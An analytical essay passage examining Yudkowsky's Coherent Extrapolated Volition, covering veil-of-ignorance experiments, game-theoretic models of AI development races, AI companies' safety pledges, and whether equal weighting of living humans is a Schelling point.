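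The argument is weakest against someone who already controls the AI and wants the world for himself. He needs no advice, and nobody can make him remove his name from the instructions he writes. Yudkowsky did not claim otherwise. He set aside projects run by Dennises and projects whose programmers lacked the moral caution to fear their own flaws. His test can guide builders who want to act well. Outsiders can also use it to question builders who say they want to act well, by asking a company or government whether it would be content for its worst rival to use the same rule.

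### The veil of ignorance and the golden rule

The test resembles one the philosopher John Rawls proposed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which asks what principles people would choose for a society if they did not know their place in it. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that people behind this "veil of ignorance" know nothing of their own status, race, gender, assets, abilities, education or psychological dispositions. Yudkowsky removes only the adviser's name from the advice, so the adviser still knows these things. Rawls's method deals better with favouritism that doesn't name anyone, because people who don't know whether they are pious or rich cannot gain by weighting votes for piety or wealth.

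But Rawls asks people to imagine their ignorance, so a rich man has to pretend not to know that he is rich. The al-Qaeda programmers know who they are and what they believe, but they really don't know whether they are right. The results also differ in kind. In the version that *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes, Rawls's people choose equal basic liberties for all. They allow social and economic inequalities only if these are attached to positions open to everyone and benefit the least advantaged most. Yudkowsky would have regarded such principles, if written into an AI, as another bill of rights.

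The economist John Harsanyi used a similar veil and reached a different conclusion. Suppose four people can live under rule A, which gives them incomes of 1, 10, 10 and 10, or rule B, which gives them 4, 5, 5 and 5. Harsanyi's chooser, who is equally likely to be any of the four, expects an income of (1 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4 = 7.75 under A and 4.75 under B, and picks A. Rawls's chooser compares the lowest incomes, 1 and 4, and picks B. Both choosers are impartial, so impartiality alone does not determine the rule.

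Under the golden rule, you treat others as you would want them to treat you, so you imagine being the person affected. A zealot could pass this test by sincerely saying that, if he were an unbeliever, he would want someone to convert him by force. Yudkowsky's version is "act as you would wish another to act in your shoes", so you imagine someone else having your power. The zealot fails this test because he does not want an atheist with an AI to cure him of religion by force.

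### Experiments behind the veil

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested how people choose a principle for an AI when they don't know how it will affect them. The team, based mainly at the AI company DeepMind, recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

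Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees from fields of unequal density, and expected a bigger harvest to earn a bigger bonus. The other three members were computer bots, although participants in four of the studies believed they were playing with humans. Each participant chose the principle that an AI assistant would follow when adding to the harvest. The assistant could help the players who started worst off, or collect as many trees as possible by working in the densest fields. Some participants chose before they knew which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

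Afterwards the researchers randomly assigned everyone a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. They were most interested in people who now stood to gain by switching.

| Study | People recruited | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off | Odds ratio for keeping a choice that now cost them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 | 8.6 |
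| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Live video game | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | No significant difference |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The odds ratios compare people behind the veil with people who knew their field. A ratio of 2.6 would raise a 50 per cent share to about 72 per cent. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now profit by switching, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Among people who had first chosen the largest total harvest, the veil made little difference (29 and 33 per cent kept their choice).

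Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect more to concern for fairness than to fear of getting a bad field. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

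A study of ventilator rationing gives further evidence that the veil reduces self-serving choices. Huang and others (2020), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, asked 414 people, and then another 1,276, to imagine not knowing whether they were young or old and to say which COVID-19 patients should get scarce ventilators. Older participants, who had opposed favouring the young, came to support it.

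Which impartial rule people choose depends on the options. Weidinger's team offered only two, and most people behind the veil preferred to help the worst-off, as Rawls predicted. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) found that the veil made people more likely to make the utilitarian choice, the one with the greatest total benefit, in medical dilemmas, charity donations and rules for self-driving cars. In an older experiment, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had 34 groups of five students choose among four principles for distributing income. Twenty-three groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. One chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible, one chose the highest average alone, two chose the highest average with a cap on inequality, and seven could not agree.

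None of this tests the step that matters most to Yudkowsky's argument. Weidinger's participants all wanted more trees, so they had competing interests but agreed on what a good harvest was. An Islamist who doesn't know whether he will be rich can still choose religious law for everyone. The participants also didn't have to accept a prediction of what their wiser selves would choose in place of their own choice.

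Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Weidinger's studies with human participants. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, instead reran Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents playing students. In the main run, 29 of 33 groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and only three failed to agree. When they varied the language, 30 of 34 groups chose it in English but only 17 of 34 in Spanish, where 15 failed to agree. The agents were not trying to predict what real people would decide. Still, an AI that extrapolated humanity by simulating such discussions could find more agreement than people would reach, and its answer might depend on the language it used.

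## Removing the motive to fight over the AI's starting code

People who expect a rival's AI to shut them out of the future have a reason to build their own faster, sabotage the rival or start a war. The builders' second answer was that they could remove this motive. If the winner of the race switched on an AI that served everyone, the losers would fare about as well as the winner, so nobody would gain much by coming first. The argument is about safety as well as fairness, because people in a race have less time to be careful.

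### Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard

Hibbard called for regulation in 2003 partly because he expected powerful people and institutions to manipulate the arrival of superintelligence to protect their positions. In an email of 10 May headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) replied, "There is nothing to fight over." His reasons differed depending on whether the builders knew how to give an AI values.

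Builders who did not know how to give an AI the values they chose would gain nothing by winning, because their AI "would not hear what they thought they had said" and would destroy everyone, including them. Anyone who fought over its values was therefore "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Builders who could give an AI any set of values could give it values that represented the whole species. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that someone who had mastered such a difficult art would use it for anything as "small and mean" as a company's profits or a government's military power. Once builders committed themselves to a fair method, nobody would have a setting they could knowingly adjust in their own favour.

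He thought Hibbard wanted regulation because he pictured AI differently, and he attributed six assumptions to him:

1. AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals, like any other technology.
2. An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everyone has much the same theory and kind of AI.
3. No AI improves itself rapidly, so there is no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, and AIs enter society a bit at a time.
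4. Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because giving it a morality is easy.
5. Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
6. Some features of an AI make an important difference to society, and officials can understand them. Society's interests conflict with the builders' over these features, and the conflict matters more than anything society would lose by overruling more competent people.

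Yudkowsky rejected all six. He added that he might treat the matter as ordinary politics if an AI could not rapidly improve itself and officials could understand what was in dispute.

Hibbard (2003) answered the next day in the same thread. He denied saying that AIs would serve only short-term goals or that building a safe one would be easy, and asked of the third assumption, "Where did this come from?" He did think that powerful organisations would get the essential algorithms, because nobody had kept important algorithms secret for long. He also thought officials could regulate AI, as they regulate nuclear power, though he didn't claim it would be simple. He stood by the sixth assumption, arguing that an AI built to maximise profits might empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and that one built for military victory might kill a lot of people.

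The sixth assumption matters most, because people have something to fight over if an AI's owner can set it to favour the owner. Yudkowsky showed that skilled builders could choose fair values, but he only guessed that people clever enough to succeed would have the character to do so. Yet a year later, in his thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers, he supposed that zealots might have the skill.

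His point about unskilled builders also gives other people a reason to fight. If a careless project is about to kill everybody, its rivals should want to stop it, whatever values its builders hope to give the AI. The 2003 argument could at best end the conflict over an AI's values, but people would still fight over who is competent to build one.

### The more cautious version

In the CEV paper of 2004, Yudkowsky was less sure. Leaving aside selfish and incautious projects, he asked whether the others would have anything to fight over, and answered, "I honestly don't know." They might still prefer different definitions of what people want. He guessed that two careful projects would agree that they didn't know whether their interests conflicted, and that they could "agree not to care" as long as they didn't know. He couldn't check this guess because he knew of at most one project that met his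 standard.

He also wrote that a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. But the other player may still betray an altruist who cooperates, and a project that slows down out of goodwill may lose.

Bostrom restated the argument in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*. He thought that giving everyone an equal say would make people less likely to fight over who builds the first superintelligence. He wanted to avoid such conflict because it does harm and stops people working together on safety. He also noted that CEV lets groups with opposed ideals each hope that their own will win completely, which a plan to divide the future between them would not. Bostrom's claim is easier to defend than the claim that there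 would be "nothing to fight over", because it requires only that people have less motive to fight.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out how much a weaker motive would help. In their model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

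Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Builders who promise that their AI will serve everyone are trying to lower their rivals' enmity towards them.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival raises its expected payoff by se, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The team therefore gains εse/μ from the cut. It also loses ε/n, the extra risk of disaster multiplied by its chance of winning. The teams settle where the gain equals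 the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety (s = 1) if that value exceeds 1.

With five teams, μ = 2 and enmity at 1, each team chooses s = 2/(1 × 5) = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, s rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. At 0.4 the teams choose complete safety, although each would still rather win. Rivals therefore don't have to believe the promise fully for it to work. Merging the five teams into two would also produce complete safety, even with enmity at 1, because s would be 2/(1 × 2) = 1.

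The promise helps less when the teams know more. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to the same five teams.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 17% | 27% |

When every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to 1. With a lead of 0.25, it chooses 0.25 if enmity is 1 and 0.5 if enmity is 0.5. Lower enmity therefore raises safety, but a close race is still dangerous because the lead is small.

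### Newer models

The teams in that model choose their level of safety once and cannot react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. The level of capability that people can handle safely rises at a steady rate, and once either firm exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm cares only about its own profits, which fall when its rival advances.

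If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the race cannot last, because each firm does better by slowing down. In between, either racing or slowing down can persist, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other. Selfish firms may therefore slow down without any promise to share the future, if they are frightened enough. Fudenberg and Koh also note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they cared about the harm a disaster would do to other people.

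Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, the teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, a firm that can hide its progress for a while has more reason to break the truce, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because firms in the newer model can punish a rival that speeds up, but only once they notice.

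*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a gloomier result. In its analysis, a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, whichever went first. Waiting therefore offers no protection, so the shared danger doesn't affect either side's choice, and the fear of coming second decides it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the idea that each side does best by racing whatever the other does. They argue that people overestimate the benefits of racing, and that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

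The temptation to take risks also depends on position in the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. It notes that a state in front can pause from a position of strength, while one behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. In that experiment's game, two players who are always safe earn 59 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earns 121.6 if no disaster strikes. Playing unsafe against a safe player therefore raises expected earnings only if the chance of disaster is below 1 − 59/121.6, or about 51 per cent. A builder's promise has to reassure those who are behind, who are the most tempted to take risks.

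Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closest to measuring what the promise could achieve. He models three companies as AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting how much computing power each company puts into research, it would take 69 months, with a risk of about 4 per cent.

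Gan attributes the gap to competition for a commercial prize and to each company ignoring the part of the danger that falls on the others. If the risk at full speed is 75 per cent, removing the competition first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap, which would bring the risk down to about 11 per cent or less. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the same step closes 69 per cent of the gap. Removing the competition closes less of the gap if the companies already take the danger to others into account. Averaged over both orders, competition accounts for 65 per cent of the gap when the full-speed risk is 75 per cent, and 44 per cent when it is 25 per cent.

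These figures describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's worked example and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race. Still, the figures suggest that the builders identified the larger of the two forces, at least where the danger is great. A company that promised only to share its winnings would leave the other force in place. A company that really served everyone would also take into account the danger to everyone, so it would have a reason to slow down even if its rivals did not.

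### What rivals would have to believe

The promise can reduce enmity only if rivals believe it, and they cannot easily check what a project will do once it has won. They must also believe that the builders will still be in charge. Hibbard doubted they would be, because he expected the US government to take over any successful project, though he allowed that officials might first invite the team to cooperate if its members could get security clearances. If he was right, even builders of perfect integrity could not give rivals the assurance they needed, because the rivals would be dealing with a state that had promised nothing.

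The race model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the other teams trust some builders, and so feel an enmity of only 0.1 towards them. But they also think there is an even chance that a government will seize the AI, and they feel an enmity of 1 towards that government. Their average enmity is then 0.55. If all five teams are in this position, each chooses a safety level of 2/(0.55 × 5), or about 0.73, and the chance of disaster is 27 per cent. If they expected no seizure, they would choose complete safety.

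Rivals must also care more about how the future turns out than about winning. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes states that don't, giving each the utility U = m₁ − ψm₂, where m₁ is the state's own AI capability, m₂ is its opponent's, and ψ measures how much it resents the opponent's strength. If ψ is 1 and both capabilities are 10, U is 0. If the state's own capability then rises to 90 and its opponent's to 100, U falls to −10, even though the state is nine times as capable as before. A government that thinks this way would object to a rival's victory even if the rival were generous.

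*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Such officials would have an enmity close to 1, or even above 1, where they would prefer a disaster to the rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues left enmities above 1 out of their model.

Finally, CEV removes the motive to fight only if rivals expect the winner to succeed technically. Imagine two teams that both want to run CEV and have no enmity. Each thinks that its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of working and that the other's has a 40 per cent chance. Each then believes that winning would raise humanity's chances by 40 percentage points, so the teams would race as hard as enemies even though both are sincerely altruistic.

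Yudkowsky wrote in 2003 that he saw "little or no hope" for people who were only casually interested in his methods, and in 2004 he thought that at most one project was careful enough. If he was right, his own Institute had a strong reason to finish first. Arguing that other projects would fail therefore made it harder for the builders to say that it didn't matter who won.

### Developers who promise to benefit everyone

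Leading AI companies now make promises that sound like the Institute's, but they are still racing. OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, says in its public policy agenda that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence outstrips people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and praised competition for giving people choice and helping prevent a concentration of power.

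Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on the same day. He described his strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts responsible practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He denied that this meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", but acknowledged that the strategy works best for the company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thought a complete halt was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

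Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and so pushes other companies into both races. He pointed out that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei acknowledges.

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The delay is evidence that a company will give up some of its lead for safety. But Gan finds that when one company holds back, its rivals slow down only partly, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone would.

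The companies' employees describe the same difficulty in *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 of them signed in July 2026. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. By September, as Fudenberg and Koh note, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had said they supported slowing down. Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

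This does not refute the builders' argument, because the companies have not met its conditions. A company can hope to benefit all of humanity and still intend to keep its profits, its control of the AI and its government's goodwill. The builders of a CEV would have to accept no more say than anyone else, and none of these companies has offered to do that. Amodei's remark about authoritarian states also shows that he does not expect every possible winner to serve everyone. His enmity towards some rivals is high, and given his beliefs about them, we would expect him to race under the model.

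What AI developers compete for has also changed. Yudkowsky was thinking of a hard takeoff, after which almost everything would depend on the AI's values. Today's companies win or lose customers, staff and investment years before anyone builds such an AI, and a promise about that AI would not share those gains. So far, events fit Hibbard's expectation that powerful organisations would all get hold of the essential algorithms, since no American company stays far ahead of the others for long. A hard takeoff may still come, since *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Yudkowsky was right that giving an AI good values would be hard, which is much of the reason the companies' own leaders want more time.

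The race does refute a more hopeful version of the argument, in which rivals relax once each says it wants what is best for humanity. It also shows a risk in how Yudkowsky framed the question in 2004. He set aside every project that lacked moral caution, and if racing is taken as proof that a project lacks it, no race could count as evidence against his argument. A fair test would need two projects that had committed to the same starting procedure, trusted each other's engineering and had nothing else to gain by winning, and the argument would be wrong if they still raced.

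The companies have begun asking for what Hibbard wanted. Amodei proposes legislation that would require audits and limit how fast companies may let AI improve itself. In 2003 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that there was "not a chance" of forcing people to build a Friendly AI against their will. Yudkowsky may have been right, but a government could more easily make companies slow down than make them benevolent, and a limit that applied to all of them would work even if none believed the others' promises.

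## Whether extrapolating everyone is a natural point of agreement

Builders who promise that their AI will serve everyone still have to decide who "everyone" is and how much each person's wishes count. Rivals could fight over those details as hard as over the AI's values. Yudkowsky thought they wouldn't need to, because extrapolating every living human and giving each the same weight is a more obvious choice than the alternatives. People who agree on little else might all accept it.

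### What a Schelling point is

A Schelling point, or focal point, is an option that people settle on without bargaining because each expects the others to find it obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling described the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had arranged neither a place nor a time and could not get in touch. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

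A Schelling point need not be fair. Grand Central is a more convenient meeting place for someone who lives nearby than for someone who has to cross the city. Unlike a treaty, a Schelling point has no signatories and no penalty for going elsewhere. People keep to it because they would otherwise miss the meeting.

In Schelling's problem, nobody can hold a meeting alone, but a project that had a superintelligence could make it follow the project's own wishes without anyone else's agreement. This weakens the builders' argument, because rival projects face Schelling's problem only while they can still obstruct one another, or while none of them knows who will win.

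### Alice, Bob and the people who will build the AI

The argument on Arbital starts at this early stage. Alice and Bob expect to disagree even after an AI has extrapolated their wishes. The AI will also affect Carol, as well as Dennis and Evelyn, who will work on it. Alice wants the AI to follow only her extrapolated wishes, so she has to persuade the other three to prefer them to Bob's.

She could say that morality is on her side, but Bob can say the same, and nobody has computed the result of extrapolating either of them. Her only useful argument is that her extrapolated wishes will probably be closer to those of Carol, Dennis and Evelyn than Bob's will. Yudkowsky replied that if those three care about getting what they would want, they may as well ask the AI to extrapolate all five people, which he called "the obvious Schelling point".

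The reply works against Alice alone, but less well against a coalition. If all five have an equal say, each has a fifth of the influence. Three of them could agree to extrapolate only themselves and have a third each. The two they left out could then offer one of the three 40 per cent and keep 30 per cent each, leaving all three members of the new coalition better off. A similar offer can upset any division, so people tired of haggling might settle on equal shares, the only division that doesn't require choosing whom to exclude. But if Alice, Carol and Dennis share a religion, they have an obvious reason to stick together, and their religion becomes a rival Schelling point.

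Yudkowsky compared choosing CEV to the way two scientists might settle a disagreement. Millikan believes an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams, a million times smaller. Neither wants the other's figure programmed into an AI. A compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams would be no better, because each would think it wrong by a factor of a thousand. They could still agree to give the AI the rules of probability and a preference for simple explanations, and let it work out the mass from the evidence, since each expects this method to prove him right. Yudkowsky noted that they would find this easier to accept before the AI had produced an answer.

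But the scientists have an easier task than Alice and Bob. An electron has one mass, and neither scientist gains if it turns out to be large. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that all humans are implicitly asking the same moral question, so there may be no single answer for Alice and Bob to find. The scientists also don't have to decide how much weight each of them gets, as people must before they can run CEV.

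He wanted Alice, Bob and Carol to agree now on what Dennis and Evelyn should do later, and to set up commitments or checks that would hold them to it. The obviousness of a Schelling point could help people write such an agreement quickly, but the checks would have to enforce it.

### Why the base is living humans

CEV's extrapolation base, the set of beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates, is all the humans now alive. One of Arbital's three reasons for leaving out other mammals is that extrapolated humans will include them if that is right, whereas programmers who included them from the start might make a mistake permanent. Another is that extrapolated animals might want something dreadful. In Yudkowsky's example, they outvote the humans and choose a world in which they become God-Emperors ruling over other, suffering animals.

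The third reason is fairness between people. Many people don't care about animals and could object if the programmers guaranteed animals a share of the future's influence. Someone who does care can use some of their own influence to protect animals. Yudkowsky expected this to be enough, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once they had a superintelligence, so a small minority that strongly objected should prevail.

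Only this third reason keeps the project's contributors from extrapolating just themselves, because the rest of humanity can object to being left out. Animals do not fund the project, decide whether to tolerate it, or get angry with people who seem to be taking over the world. Yudkowsky concluded that animals are not part of the Schelling point.

He treated the dead similarly. He acknowledged that the physicist Leo Szilard and the mathematician I. J. Good did as much for humanity as many living people, and that their wishes would hardly be alien. But "the people who are still alive" is a simple group that includes everyone in current politics, and if most extrapolated people think it right to add Szilard, they can. If they don't, he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". Thinking beings elsewhere in the universe cannot protest either, and some might have wishes as strange to us as those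 of a parasitic wasp.

Yudkowsky included babies and uncontacted tribes, although they can no more protest than Szilard can. He argued that ignoring powerless living people is more inconsiderate than ignoring the dead, that these people will live in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. Most of these reasons would also apply to some animals. A pig may live in that future, and a dog's owner might be offended on its behalf. Neither the power to object nor ordinary decency justifies including all living humans and only them, so the case for that boundary depends heavily on its simplicity.

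Commenters on *Moral Alignment*, a post proposing to align AI with the good of all sentient beings, argued about the same boundary. One wrote that people who want animals in the extrapolation base confuse morality with game theory. On this view, the base depends on "who you have to coordinate with to get a thing built", and animals can still benefit because some of the humans in it care about them. Another imagined a society in which only a quarter of the thinking, feeling beings were human, and said it would clearly be wrong not to treat the other three quarters as a primary consideration. If people create digital minds before they run CEV, "all living humans" may no longer seem the obvious group to extrapolate.

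A third commenter pointed out that the argument from coordination also has an awkward consequence. If the base depends on whose cooperation the builders need, heads of state and employees of AI companies should get far more weight than anyone else.

### Rival ways of counting

A critic in the comments under the Arbital page had already pressed this objection. The critic gave Yudkowsky's characters new opinions, most of which happen to suit them:

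- Alice wants equal weight for every living person.
- Bob wants equal weight for every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate.
- Carol, who is rich, wants to weight people by their current influence in the world.
- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for every human who has ever lived.
- Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for the people who would have existed in future generations.

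The critic thought none of these was a strong Schelling point. If the purpose is to prevent conflict, the natural approach would be to give each party enough influence that it has no reason to break away. Equal weight instead takes influence from "almost every researcher, investor, and regulator", the people best placed to stop the project.

A reply under the comment began "I doubt it will satisfy you" and pointed to two sections added to the page. One explains the choice of living humans, and the other proposes that the contributors' extrapolated wishes could reject a terrible result. Neither explains why Carol would give up her advantage.

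A small example shows how much she might be giving up. Suppose the world has 100 people: five *owners* hold 60 per cent of present influence, 35 people in the *middle* hold 30 per cent, and 60 *poor* people hold 10 per cent. If they fight over the AI, there is an even chance that they ruin the future for everyone. Otherwise they divide it according to their influence. The table gives each group's percentage share of the future.

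| Group | Equal weight per person | Weight by present influence | Expected share from a fight | Fight share plus an equal split of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners (5 people) | 5 | 60 | 30 | 32.5 |
| Middle (35 people) | 35 | 30 | 15 | 32.5 |
| Poor (60 people) | 60 | 10 | 5 | 35 |

The owners would rather fight than accept equal weight, because they expect 30 per cent of the future from a fight and only 5 per cent from equality. Everybody prefers weighting by influence to a fight, but 95 of the 100 people prefer equal weight to both. In the last column, which follows the critic's suggestion, each group first gets what it could expect from a fight. These shares take up half the future, and the other half is divided equally among the 100 people. Every group then does better than it would by fighting, but each owner ends up with about 11 times as much as each poor person.

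The owners would accept equal weight to avoid a fight if the fight were dangerous enough. If it ruins the future with probability d, they expect 60 × (1 − d) from fighting, which is less than the 5 they expect from equal weight only when d is more than 11/12, or about 92 per cent. Even then, they would still prefer a rule based on influence. Yudkowsky expected a careless race to kill everyone, so he could reasonably think that even the powerful would settle for an equal share. People who consider the danger smaller have less reason to think so.

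Even if a superintelligence made the future enormously rich, shares would still matter to the many people who have wishes about the world as a whole. The critic accepted that shares would hardly matter to people who only want happy, normal lives, since 5 per cent of such a future could give the owners everything they want for themselves. But if the owners want most of the universe left wild and the poor want it full of people, the two groups will compete for the same resources however rich everyone is.

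In the discussion under *Moral Alignment*, one commenter defended giving everyone equal weight mainly because it is simple. They argued that other parties would need to check the AI's instructions, which is easier when the rules are simple, and that the more complicated a proposal becomes, the more likely people are to race for control rather than argue about it. The commenter cared much more about avoiding a fight than about the exact weights, and pointed out that many countries already use one person, one vote. An opponent answered that no bargaining problem they knew of had ended with equal weight for everyone in the world, and expected a few powerful people to negotiate an ad hoc division instead. The historical record so far supports the opponent, since no country has given everyone in the world an equal vote in its decisions.

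### What experiments show about unequal stakes

Economists have tested whether two people still choose an obvious option when it suits one of them slightly better than the other. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked people to imagine playing a game with a University of Chicago student. Each player had to choose one of two Chicago skyscrapers without communicating, and they would win money only if they chose the same one. In the symmetric version, they would win the same amount whichever building they both chose. In the asymmetric version, one player would win slightly more if they both chose the first building, and the other would win slightly more if they both chose the second.

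Players often matched by choosing the more prominent option when the payoffs were equal, but prominence lost much of its effect and players often failed to match when the payoffs differed even slightly. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) report in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* that in Crawford's two-option games a difference of as little as 2 per cent could bring the success rate below that of random choice.

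Players who try to outguess each other can do worse at matching than players who toss coins. Two players choosing at random between two options match half the time. If they have different favourites and each picks their own with probability p, they match with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest, at one half, when p is one half. At p = 0.7 it falls to 42 per cent, and it is the same if each picks the other player's favourite 70 per cent of the time.

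Crawford and colleagues suggest that people in these games use level-k reasoning. A level-1 player guesses what an unreflective player would do and responds to that, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 player, and so on. None of them asks which option both players would find obvious. If governments reasoned this way about CEV, each would consider how its rivals were likely to cheat and plan accordingly, even if all of them recognised equal weight as the natural compromise.

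An experiment by Faillo and colleagues, which Isoni and colleagues describe, is more encouraging for the builders. Players chose among three options and earned nothing unless they picked the same one. The first option paid 10 to one player and 9 to the other, and the second reversed these amounts. When the third paid 9 to each, 69 per cent of players chose it. When it paid 9 to one and 8 to the other, only 5.6 per cent did, although it was still the odd one out. People will give up their favourite for an equal and distinctive compromise when they lose little by doing so. In the 9-and-9 game, the compromise paid a player as much as the other player's favourite did. The owners in the table would have to give up much more, since equal weight would give them a twelfth of what they could get from a rule based on influence.

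Yudkowsky's argument also relies on ignorance, because Alice and Bob have to agree before anyone knows what the AI will conclude. Isoni and colleagues tested a similar situation. Two players saw a table with two discs, and each claimed one or both without communicating. A player might earn £10 from one disc and £11 from the other, but if both players claimed the same disc, neither earned anything. The obvious solution was for each to take the nearer disc. Some players knew both sides' payoffs, some knew only their own, and others knew no exact values.

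The researchers had expected players to use the obvious solution more often when they couldn't tell whether their interests conflicted. But players who knew only their own payoffs did no better than players who knew there was a conflict, and possibly did worse. They found it hard to ignore what they knew about their own interests, even though it couldn't help them coordinate. Players who didn't know any payoffs did better, but not as well as players who knew there was no conflict. Rich Carol resembles the players who knew only their own payoffs, because she can't predict what CEV will conclude but knows that equal weight will reduce her say.

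High stakes may not help rivals agree either. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes made people choose the prominent option more often when the payoffs were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal. So an argument that rivals will choose the obvious solution because the whole future is at stake would need other support.

These players were strangers who could not talk and made a single choice for small or imaginary sums, whereas companies and governments can negotiate for years. Schelling argued that talking may change less than one would expect. If a negotiation has a deadline and treats both sides alike, each must choose in the last round without hearing from the other. If both know how that round would go, neither will accept less beforehand. But real negotiators can also offer side payments and agree to inspections. Such a deal could give the owners something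 in return for accepting equal weight, though it would be a treaty rather than a Schelling point.

### Gaining weight by multiplying oneself

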